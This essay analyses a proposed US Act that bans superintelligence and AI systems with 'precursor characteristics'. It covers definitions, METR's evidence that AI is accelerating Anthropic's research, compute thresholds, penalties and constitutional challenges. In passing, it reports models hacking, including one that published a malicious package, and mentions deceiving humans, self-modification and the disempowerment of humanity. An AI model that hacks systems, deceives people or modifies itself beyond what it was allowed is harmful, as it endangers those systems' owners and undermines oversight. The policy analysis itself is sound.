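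Sanders and Casar seem to have been the first to threaten AI companies with dissolution. The minimum fine in S. 2938 comes to $365 million a year, which a very large company might treat as a cost of doing business, but it could not treat dissolution that way. Aguirre had already proposed punishing individuals, with criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases.

The final new provision in the bill instructs a civilian department to supervise the destruction of a superintelligence that has already been built. Most of the earlier proposals focus on preventing anyone from building one, and MIRI's draft raises the possibility of attacks on data centres if prevention is failing. Sanders and Casar have not explained how officials would destroy an AI that, by the Act's definition, might be able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

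## What counts as superintelligence once a statute has to define it?

The people who signed the 2025 Statement could have different ideas of what superintelligence meant without causing any harm, but the Act's definition would determine whether an engineer's work was a crime.

The 2025 Statement describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September sets a much lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". According to Stan, the bill of 23 September covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks.

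The texts differ partly in which humans they compare AI with. A system would meet the Statement's description only if it were better at mathematics than the best living mathematician. The sponsors' summary refers only to "human" performance, which could mean that of an average adult, a competent professional or a leading expert, and press accounts of the bill are no more precise. The average adult would be a low standard for a task like drafting contracts, which most adults cannot do.

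Bengio, Tegmark and others proposed a measurable definition of AGI in a paper that compared AI with a well-educated adult, as described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*. The Department of Artificial Intelligence, or a court, would also have to choose a standard of comparison before it could apply the Act.

The word "most" causes a different problem, because someone has to list the domains to count, and the result depends on how the list divides them. Suppose a regulator lists 20 fields and a model beats people in 12 of them, so it counts as a superintelligence. If the regulator then splits each of the other eight fields in two, the same model leads in only 12 of 28 and is legal again.

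### Which systems each version covers

The table applies the three definitions to some imaginary systems. It assumes that "human performance" means that of a competent professional.

| System | 2025 Statement | Summary of 3 September | Bill of 23 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equals professionals at nearly all desk work and beats them at none of it | No | Yes | No |
| Beats professionals at most desk work but cannot run a business for several years | No | Yes | Yes |
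| Far surpasses every human at essentially all mental work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mediocre at most things but able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Good only at AI research, which it greatly speeds up | No | No | Not a superintelligence, but illegal because of a precursor characteristic |

The summary plainly covers AGI, but the bill leaves out systems that merely equal people. If OpenAI's president was right that Astra could qualify as AGI, then on the day the sponsors announced the ban, OpenAI released a system that the summary's wording forbids.

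That exclusion is probably smaller than it looks. AI abilities are uneven, and computers already have large advantages in speed and recall. By the time a system's weakest skills reach the human level, many of its other skills will be well above it. The first AGI could therefore exceed people in most domains and still fall under the bill. Dropping the word "match" mainly exempts systems whose abilities are all close to the human level, which nobody is likely to build.

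Sanders and Casar do not seem to have explained why they dropped "match", and neither Roll Call nor Cappelletti gives a reason. The sponsors were already using both standards on 3 September. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that day about systems that "surpass human intelligence", while the one-page summary had "match or exceed". The published record fits two explanations. The sponsors may have meant "surpass" from the start and carried "match" over from the older Senate bill whose wording the summary resembles, or they may have narrowed the ban deliberately after critics read the summary.

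President Trump has since made the word "superintelligence" less useful by applying it to all AI. On 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, he told the United Nations that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake", as Roll Call reported. A week later he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as the name for all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Under that usage, a call to ban superintelligence can sound like a call to ban even ordinary AI software such as spam filters. The order did not change the legal definition of AI, however, and the Act has its own definition, so a court applying the Act could ignore the order.

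### Marcus's objection

Marcus (2026), who had signed the 2023 pause letter, was one of the first critics of the Act. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, he opposed it on 3 September, when only the announcement and the summary existed. He supported an AI agency, which he had recommended to the Senate in 2023, and thought a temporary pause might be necessary, perhaps for years. But he rejected a "permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI".

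He objected that the proposal was too broad, that it was naive about how hard AI is to benchmark, and that authoritarians could "play games with the rules". He also thought it focused on hypothetical dangers, such as an AI planning to disempower humanity, at the expense of present ones.

Marcus slightly overstated the Act's breadth. As summarized, the Act would ban developing and deploying superintelligent systems, but a university could still study how such a system might behave. He also reproduced a post on X claiming that the Act would pause all AI development in the United States, but the summary refers only to advanced AI.

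The revised definition does little to answer his criticism. He described the target as superhuman AI, which the bill still bans. His point about benchmarking applies at least as strongly to "most domains or tasks", and it carries weight because he co-wrote the AGI paper and had seen how much work a measurable definition takes. The sponsors partly addressed his other complaint by adding the precursor characteristics, since hacking and help with weapons are dangers people already face, but this made the Act considerably broader.

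Marcus suggested that Sanders and Casar borrow wording from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Under that wording, developers could still build narrow tools and systems well below the current frontier. They could build anything with more "combined intelligence, generality, and autonomy" only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that people could keep it under control.

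This avoids having to define superintelligence, because it compares a new model with the best systems of the day and puts the burden of proof on the developer. Somebody would still have to decide whether the new model had more combined intelligence than the last one, and how much evidence amounts to high assurance. A mistaken refusal would delay the developer, whereas under the Act a developer who misjudged its own model might already have broken the law.

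### Do today's models have a precursor characteristic?

The bill's first listed trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. By late 2026, there was unusually good evidence about whether AI does this, most of it from one company.

#### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, the independent group that helped analyse the Hugging Face break-in, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work lasted eleven weeks, ending on 29 October, and occupied roughly 2.5 full-time researchers. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its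 models.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

A company that buys more chips or hires more people will improve its models faster, so faster progress alone does not show that AI is the cause. Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration and thought that other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

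The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. When METR analysed the benchmarks in other reasonable ways, it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap may exist because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Most of the benchmark tasks also have clear answers, unlike much real research.

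Outsiders have to take METR's word for the rest of the case that AI deserves most of the credit. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR disclosed that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster, which is plausible.

METR studied a company whose staff use unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, looking only at released models, one could explain the scores by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The internal models rule out that explanation. The best evidence of acceleration therefore concerns systems that customers did not have. The Act would cover those systems too, because it applies to internal use.

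METR has also tested public models on skills that matter in AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that these skills are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The difficulty of measuring them makes the Act harder to enforce, because a department that cannot measure an ability cannot easily tell a developer whether its model has it.

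#### How great is "greatly"?

The Act's wording covers AI that substantially speeds up research before fully automating it, a stage that a law against "automating" research alone would have missed. Anthropic had earlier argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its model Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument, in part because Anthropic had considered full automation and missed the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially well before then.

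Six months later, METR was more concerned. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still considered the catastrophic risk from the company's July models to be low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy defines its threshold for "dramatic" acceleration much more precisely than the Act defines its first trait. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), overall progress must be at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause, rather than extra compute or other inputs. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it might "imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from the published report that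 the company had already met it.

She also argued that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger effect on the researchers. Her reasoning starts from an identity:

effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

The multiplier represents better methods, so it doubles if a new training technique gets the same result from half the computation. Suppose that, before AI helped, training compute and better methods each contributed one unit of growth a year. Doubling the total from two to four while compute still contributes one requires three from better methods, so methods must improve three times as fast. If compute had contributed half as much as methods, they would have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

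Researchers need both time and computing power for experiments to find better methods. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power matter equally, and the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. With no extra computing power, doubling the rate takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. She then raises the nine to roughly ten because the easy ideas are found first. On that estimate, each researcher does ten days of work a day. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelve.

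The factor of ten is much less secure than METR's 1.9, and Cotra herself calls it very uncertain. It depends on a convenient formula and on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. Self-reports of productivity are also poor evidence. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because people find it hard to judge productivity accurately.

For a court, the main problem is that the speedup at the same laboratory in the same month could be 1.4, 1.9 or 10 times, depending on what is measured. Lawyers could dispute whether a 40% speedup is "great", but hardly anyone would deny that a tenfold one is. The Act refers to accelerating "the process" of research, which could mean how fast the models improve or how fast the researchers work. Whether the Constitution allows a criminal law to leave this much undefined is a separate question.

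Drafters could replace "greatly" with a number, as Anthropic did, but developers who knew the limit still might not know whether they had exceeded it. A limit of two times would fall in the middle of METR's range, even though METR had eleven weeks inside the company with access that few regulators have ever had.

#### The other traits

Existing models can more easily show the remaining traits, because the wording in press reports sets no minimum level for them. Mythos 5 published a malicious package that real systems installed, which is good evidence that it can hack. A chatbot that bluffs well at poker can deceive humans. An agent that edits its own standing instructions has arguably modified its own functions.

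Judges do not always read words this literally, and a sensible department might confine "deceive" to deception about safety. According to the sponsors' section-by-section summary, Stan even describes self-modification as a warning sign, which might only call for closer monitoring. But the bill, as Reason quotes it, bans any system that displays one of the traits, and courts apply the bill if the summary differs from it.

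### Would the Act ban existing AI?

Reason argues that the definition would cover today's models, relying mainly on the sponsors' own statements. Their press release credited today's models with hacking and automating AI research, and either trait is enough to meet the definition. Reason concedes that people could debate whether the doubling METR found counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But it adds that "automate" has no such qualifier, so a system that automates research would be illegal however small the gain.

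The argument is strong, but it leaves the meaning of "automate" unsettled. A press release is a political document, and a court would want evidence about a particular model. Claude does not yet run Anthropic's research. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from the company's internal data and forecasts that Claude will lead that research by mid-2027 and be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Today's models qualify if "automate" means doing a substantial part of the job without a person, but not if it means doing all of it. The drafters put "greatly accelerate" alongside "automate", which suggests they wanted to cover partial automation too. This favours Reason's reading.

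The best answer to *Reason* is that its reading is correct but is not an objection, because the bill, like the earlier plans with red lines, is meant to take effect while the systems are still manageable. Sanders and Casar deliberately said that current models have these abilities, which was their reason for acting. *Reason* reports that when the podcast *Machine Gods* asked Casar how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work, in an interview released on 11 November, he pointed to the Act.

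METR's findings make this answer more persuasive than it would have been a year earlier. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra goes further and says that if the gains compound, what she calls a naive extrapolation of the trend leads to superintelligence within a year. Many things could slow the trend, including a shortage of compute for experiments. But if AI might go from greatly speeding up research to outperforming everyone that quickly, a legislator who waits for clear proof that AI outperforms everyone could have very little time to act.

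A measure that bans the best models already in use in order to catch systems early is a ban on those models, so the usual description of the bill as a ban on superintelligence is inaccurate. Casar correctly told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, but possessing a leading model might become a crime, which would matter to a hospital or a bank that relies on one. The 2025 Statement instead called for a halt to developing a technology that did not yet exist, and some of its signatories presumably use Claude or ChatGPT every day.

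The sponsors could also have responded to the same early warning with a milder measure than a ban. Once a model showed a listed trait, the law could require its developer to notify the department, allow inspectors in and halt the next training run, while customers kept the model they had. As written, the bill treats a model that is slightly useful to AI researchers the same as one that replaces them, so the presence of a listed trait doesn't show how close the danger is. After METR's report, Lorica noted that regulators still had to settle what counts as AI-driven self-improvement.

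### The line at 10²⁵ operations

The pause, unlike the bans, applies above a numerical threshold. A standard rule of thumb estimates the operations in a language model's main training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, each about three-quarters of an English word. The six comes from the operations the computer does for each token, about two per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

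A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 8.3 trillion tokens, comes out almost exactly at the Act's threshold:

6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (8.3 × 10¹²) = 9.96 × 10²⁴ ≈ 10²⁵

A developer could reach the same total training compute with half the parameters and twice the text. In models built from many specialised parts, only the parameters used to process each token count towards that total. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, which kept its training compute well below the threshold.

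OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates it at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the Act's threshold. In March 2023, the signatories of the pause letter wanted laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three and a half years later, Sanders and Casar set their threshold below GPT-4's estimated training compute, so the Act's pause would prevent a company from training a new model the size of one that the public was already using in 2023.

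A compute threshold can be far off in both directions. The pause would cover a clumsily trained model that crossed 10²⁵ operations even if it were worse than its rivals. Missing a capable model is the more dangerous error, and it could happen because the law would limit training compute but not the multiplier in Cotra's identity. If methods improve threefold a year, the rate that MIRI's treaty drafters cited, then after one year a developer could match today's 10²⁵ model with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If AI assistance doubled the rate at which methods improve, the yearly factor would be nine, and the developer would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁴. The threshold would therefore become outdated fastest when AI is speeding up AI development, the situation that most worries the sponsors.

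Training compute also doesn't measure how much computation a model uses after training. An AI that can work on a problem for days, or run as thousands of copies, achieves more than the same AI answering one question at a time. Mowshowitz quotes a rough estimate by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. A difference of that size would help explain how a model can seem like a handy assistant to a customer and still transform the work of the laboratory that made it.

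The precursor characteristics apply to models of any size and are meant to cover those the threshold misses. But they cannot be as precise as the threshold, because no formula gives a model's abilities before a training run.

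## How do a permanent ban and prison terms change the original demand?

Both open letters called for AI developers to stop, either for a minimum time or until certain conditions were met. Neither specified a punishment for developers who carried on. In the Act, Sanders and Casar gave their ban on superintelligence no end date and made breaking it a crime.

### When would each stop end?

| Stop | What would end it | Who decides | If nobody acts |
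|---|---|---|---|
| The 2023 pause letter | At least six months pass | The laboratories | Developers can resume |
| The 2025 Statement | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | Not specified | The prohibition continues |
| Data centre moratorium, March 2026 | Congress passes AI safeguards and explicitly ends the moratorium | Congress | The moratorium continues |
| The Act's pause | The new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules | In practice, the president, the Senate and the department | The pause continues |
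| The Act's ban on superintelligence | Repeal or amendment | Congress and the president | The ban continues |

Under the 2023 letter, delay favoured the developers. Under all the later proposals in the table, delay prolongs the stop.

Under the Act, the pause could end without another vote by Congress. MeriTalk reported that the pause would last until Congress established safety rules, but that describes Sanders's moratorium bill.

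The sponsors' summary includes no procedure for lifting the ban on superintelligence, and neither Stan nor Reason describes one. "Permanent" therefore seems to mean that the ban has no expiry date and that no official can waive it. A later Congress could still repeal it, but 41 senators could usually block the repeal.

The sponsors' arguments support a conditional ban better than a permanent one. In an interview quoted by Fortune, Sanders asked whether people want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". That objection weakens once scientists can show that control is reliable. In November, Casar proposed a separate, "skinny" bill against recursive self-improvement, and in an interview cited by Reason he wanted it to apply "until we have better control on the situation". That condition is much closer to the 2025 Statement than to the permanent ban he sponsored.

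### Should the ban be permanent?

The best argument for a permanent ban is that any official with the power to lift it would come under enormous pressure to do so. The companies seeking permission would employ many of the experts who understood the evidence, and could offer jobs to the officials judging it. Economists call the result regulatory capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. A permanent ban avoids this by giving no department the power to approve a superintelligence.

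A condition for lifting the ban would give companies a reason to prepare for its end. If the ban might end in five years, an investor could sensibly fund the chips and research needed to build a superintelligence on the first legal day. That investment looks much worse under a permanent ban.

Expiry dates have their own risk, because opponents can end a ban just by preventing a vote to renew it. The federal assault weapons ban, passed in 1994 with a ten-year limit, lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

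But a permanent ban would stay in force whatever scientists learned. Suppose that in 2045 researchers in many countries agree that they can build a superintelligence that people can reliably correct and switch off, and that it would probably cure many diseases. Their agreement would meet the 2025 Statement's first condition, but building the system would still be a crime under the Act, and a minority of senators could block repeal. The ban would also weaken one incentive for safety research, because a company that learned how to control a superintelligence still could not build one.

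Requiring Congress to repeal the ban partly replaces the Statement's second condition, strong public support, because elected politicians would be unlikely to legalise superintelligence if most voters strongly opposed it. It doesn't replace the first condition, broad scientific consensus on safety, because Congress could repeal the ban during a recession or an arms race without any evidence that the technology had become safe.

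The sponsors could have kept officials from lifting the ban while still allowing for new evidence. For example, the bill could require an independent scientific panel to report every few years, and guarantee a vote in both chambers if the panel found that the Statement's safety condition had been met. The ban would continue unless Congress voted to end it, so a department captured by industry could not lift it, and it would not lapse if a deadline were missed.

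The department could also weaken a permanent ban by interpreting it narrowly. Officials could not approve a superintelligence, but they might decide that a particular system did not beat humans in "most" domains and so was not covered. Courts could overrule them, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. But a court can correct a lenient decision only if someone with the legal right to sue challenges it.

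### What if the president never staffs the department?

The pause depends on appointments, and presidents control most of them. The president nominates the heads of Cabinet departments, the Senate confirms them, and the president can dismiss them at will. The Supreme Court upheld this power to dismiss executive officers in *Myers v. United States* (1926).

President Trump could well obstruct the Act. The day before it was introduced, he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence "wins", according to Roll Call. If Congress passed the Act over the veto of a president with these views, that president could still obstruct it by nominating nobody.

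Legally, that would be a strange way to resist. Leaving the department empty would keep American companies below 10²⁵ operations indefinitely. A president who wanted faster AI development would have three better options:

1. **Staff the department quickly with people who oppose regulation.** They could write clear but undemanding rules, which would end the pause, and then grant charters freely. The bans would remain, but the same people would be responsible for enforcing them.
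2. **Declare the department ready when it is not.** A handful of officials might count as "fully staffed" if the president had asked for only a handful. Opponents would have to persuade a court that the pause was still in force.
3. **Leave the department empty and tell prosecutors to ignore the law.** Companies could train what they liked, without a regulator to monitor them.

Trump's handling of the TikTok ban is a recent precedent for ignoring the law. In 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, and the Supreme Court upheld it on 17 January 2025. Three days later, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days, and later extended the order several times. Apple and Google nevertheless kept TikTok out of their American app stores until February, when the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not be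 punished.

AI companies would have even more reason for caution. The usual time limit for federal prosecutions is five years, which is longer than a presidential term, so an executive who relied on one president's promise not to prosecute could face charges under the next. Some companies would probably take the risk, but their lenders and insurers might not.

A president who disliked AI or was in no hurry could make the temporary pause permanent by doing nothing. Senators could do the same by refusing to confirm anyone. After Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, Republican senators blocked the confirmation of its first director until July 2013 because they wanted to change the agency's structure. Some of the bureau's powers, including supervision of payday lenders, depended on having a director, so President Obama installed one without confirmation in January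 2012, when he considered the Senate to be in recess.

A company held up by the pause could ask a court to order the department to write its rules, because judges can compel an agency to do what the law requires, but they can't make a president nominate someone or a senator vote. The sponsors could have avoided much of this problem by naming an existing agency to do the work until the new department was ready, or by setting an end date for the pause that Congress could extend. But a fixed date would bring back the weakness of the 2023 letter, since opponents could wait for the pause to expire.

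The AI department might not last, even if it worked. In March 2025 the Education Department announced it would cut about half its staff, and in July the Supreme Court let the layoffs go ahead while a legal challenge continued. If the AI department shrank in the same way after the pause ended, companies would still need its approval to release advanced models, but there might be too few officials to give it. News reports on the bill do not explain whether the pause would then resume.

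### What prison terms change

The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted laboratories to follow protocols that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which put the burden of proof on the developer. In a criminal trial, the same standard applies to the government. To convict an engineer under the Act, prosecutors would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a system was a superintelligence, had a precursor characteristic or broke the pause. A company could therefore win its trial with a plausible argument that its model did not meet the Act's definitions, even though it would have failed the letter's test. The charter system puts the burden on the developer only when it asks for permission.

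Prosecutors could sometimes bring a case before a superintelligence exists, because the Act also covers attempts, according to its sponsors' summary. In federal law, an attempt generally requires intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. Some companies have publicly said they want to build superintelligence. If one of them repeated that aim after the Act passed and then began a large training run, prosecutors could use its announcements as evidence.

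For completed violations, prosecutors would have to prove only recklessness, not intent. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, which covers people who should have known of a risk but did not.

This matters most for people who did not build the system, because the Act covers funding and possession as well as development. An investor might commit a crime by paying for the next version of a laboratory's unreleased model, knowing that the current one had hacked other companies during tests. A graduate student might commit one by keeping a downloaded copy of a model after reading that it could help design a chemical weapon. Prosecutors would have little reason to pursue the student, but a careful university would probably tell staff to delete the file.

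Liability for recklessness could also discourage testing. If a developer tests thoroughly for hacking ability, prosecutors could later use the results to help convict it, while a developer that runs few tests can more easily say it did not know of the risk. Courts limit this tactic by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but the Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) that this requires a person to believe a fact is probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Running only a few tests would not meet that standard. The sponsors could remove much of the problem by protecting developers who promptly report a dangerous result and secure the model. Outside testers would also need protection, since they may have to handle a banned system to find out whether it is banned.

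Judges often sentence well below the maximum, but even a small chance of prison may influence an engineer more than a large fine that an employer would pay. The threat of prison also gives employees a strong reason to refuse an illegal order. Engineers who had already helped with a banned model, though, might be afraid to report it because they would be confessing to a crime.

### The corporate death penalty

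American banking law already has a counterpart to forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Since 1992, federal regulators have been able to revoke a national bank's charter after a money laundering conviction, a power that lawyers also call the death penalty. Regulators are reluctant to use it on large banks. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering. It paid heavy fines and accepted a limit on its growth, but kept its charter.

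The collapse of Arthur Andersen helps explain this reluctance. The accounting firm had about 85,000 employees worldwide when a jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. It soon stopped auditing public companies, which ended its main business. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

Dissolving an AI company could also give a dangerous model to a new owner. A dissolved company normally sells its assets to pay its creditors, and an AI company's most valuable assets might be its chips and model weights, including any banned weights the department hadn't destroyed before the sale. The chips and most of the staff would probably go to competitors, so the punishment would mainly hurt shareholders and customers. A threat that officials hesitate to carry out also deters less than its severity suggests.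 Smaller penalties, such as daily fines or a ban on training new models, would be easier to use against a company whose chatbot millions of people rely on.

### Is the penalty like the one for nuclear weapons?

The sponsors called 20 years in prison "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons", a broader comparison than the statutes support. Much of the press repeated the claim. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs* put the sentence "on a par" with that for designing a rogue nuclear weapon.

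| Law | Offence | State of mind | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 U.S.C. 2272(b) | Developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowing | 25 years to life |
| 42 U.S.C. 2272(a) | Breaking the licensing rules for nuclear material and facilities | Wilful | Up to 10 years, or up to life if the person meant to harm the US or help a foreign nation |
| 18 U.S.C. 832(a) | Helping a terrorist group or a state sponsor of terrorism with a nuclear or other mass-destruction weapons programme | Wilful or knowing | Up to 20 years |
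| The Act | Breaking the bans or the pause | Reckless or worse | Up to 20 years |

Someone who knowingly helps to develop an atomic weapon without authority faces at least 25 years in prison, so the Act's 20-year maximum is below the minimum for the crime the sponsors seem to describe. It matches the penalty for helping a terrorist power with its weapons programme. The phrase "related to" may be just broad enough to include that offence, but a reader would naturally think of someone building a bomb.

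The Act is harsher than nuclear law in another respect, because it covers recklessness, whereas all three nuclear offences in the table require people to act knowingly or wilfully. An atomic weapon is also much easier to recognise than a system with a precursor characteristic, and hardly anyone owns an atomic weapon for ordinary work. The comparison with nuclear law is most reasonable for someone who deliberately tries to build a superintelligence and much weaker for someone who keeps a useful model despite signs that it can hack.

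The nuclear licensing offence is probably the best model for much of the Act. Nuclear law sets a ten-year maximum for ordinary licensing violations and reserves the heaviest sentences for making weapons or intending serious harm. Sanders and Casar could similarly set lower penalties for breaching the pause than for trying to build a superintelligence.

### Would the law survive in court?

The legal criticism in Reason magazine is mostly about the bill's drafting. The magazine also objects that the Act bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This policy objection is serious but would not defeat the bill in court, because legislatures often ban possession of dangerous things before anyone has used them. No court has ruled on the Act, so the constitutional arguments below rest on general doctrine from cases about other subjects.

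#### Vagueness

The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a criminal law to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and to limit the discretion of police and prosecutors. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause in a sentencing law that covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was, without knowing how much risk the clause required.

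The Act's phrase "could lead to" superintelligence has a similar weakness, because nobody knows which abilities will lead to it. If the bill's list of six traits is complete, a court could apply the list and largely ignore the phrase. If the traits are only examples, a person might go to prison for possessing a system with a seventh trait the Act doesn't list, and that part of the Act would be vulnerable to a legal challenge.

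The phrase "greatly accelerate" is less vulnerable to a vagueness challenge than it looks. The justices in *Johnson* distinguished the law they struck down from the many laws under which juries apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did. A jury would similarly be applying "greatly accelerate" to one model at one laboratory. The recklessness requirement also helps the government, because a person who did not recognise a serious risk of breaking the law could not be convicted. Judges can also narrow an unclear law instead of striking it down, as the Supreme Court did in *Skilling v. United States* (2010), when it limited a broad fraud law to bribes and kickbacks.

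#### Code as speech

The First Amendment protects computer code to some extent. The leading appeals court decision is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), about a magazine that had posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The judges agreed that the program was speech, because programmers can read code and learn from it. But they upheld an order to take it down, because the law targeted what the program did when someone ran it.

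The government would make the same argument about AI and would have a stronger case, because a person wrote the DVD program, whereas training produces model weights, which are billions of numbers that hardly anyone can learn much from reading. Courts would probably ask whether the Act served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court applied that test to the TikTok law and upheld it, even though about 170 million Americans used the app.

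The First Amendment argument becomes much stronger if prosecutors treat sharing knowledge as "developing" a system, because publishing a better training method is clearly speech. Nuclear weapons raised a similar issue in 1979, when a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. An explicit exemption for published research would avoid most of this dispute.

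#### Taking of property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. Model weights would probably count as property, since the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. A company ordered to destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train would certainly ask for compensation.

The closest leading case favours the government. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a man had built his brewery before Kansas prohibited alcohol, and the ban made the building nearly worthless. The Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing, because a ban on a harmful use of property is not a taking. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Court let Virginia order landowners to cut down healthy-looking cedar trees that carried a disease deadly to apple orchards, without paying for the trees' value.

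Those precedents apply better to a model that can plan a biological attack than to one that mostly writes software and incidentally speeds up AI research. A company would have its best chance of winning if the department destroyed a model that posed no clear danger to the public. Even if the company won, the usual remedy would be compensation, and the ban would stay in force.

#### Delegation to an agency

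Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to an agency, but it may let an agency fill in details if Congress provides an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for breaking this rule only in 1935. It rejected another such challenge in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), about a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service.

According to the sponsors' summary, the new department must ensure "safe and secure development and deployment of AI". That is broad, but the Supreme Court has accepted broader instructions, including one to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest". Criminal penalties probably would not change the result. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the justices unanimously allowed the attorney general to ban new drugs temporarily, although people could go to prison for making them. Congress had required the attorney general to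 consider specific facts, such as how people were abusing a drug and the risk to public health. If the Act gives the department a similar list for deciding on charters, this would be the easiest of the four challenges for the government to defeat.

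## Can one country's law do what the earlier calls asked of the world?

The 2023 pause letter addressed "all AI labs", wherever they were. MIRI's draft agreement would bind states, which would have to control the companies on their territory. The Act is the law of one country, and Stan describes it as a ban on superintelligence "in the US". Outside the US, the sponsors depend on diplomacy and trade restrictions, which would both require a president willing to pursue them.

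### Whom the Act would reach

The Supreme Court presumes that a federal law applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), it refused to apply a US securities-fraud law to shares bought on an Australian exchange. Under the Act, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), no "person" may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a precursor characteristic, but a broad word like "person" does not overcome the presumption by itself.

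The likely results are uneven. Suppose a Chinese laboratory publishes a model that can hack, which is one of the listed traits:

| Who | Would the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The Chinese laboratory | No |
| A German manufacturer that uses the model | No |
| An American bank that downloads the model | Yes, because it possesses the model |
| An American fund that invests in the laboratory | Probably, because the Act covers funding |
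| An American company that trains a similar model in the United Arab Emirates | Unclear, though its managers and investors at home could be liable |

The German and American cases differ because many Chinese laboratories release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall those files. American businesses could therefore lose the use of a model that their foreign competitors kept.

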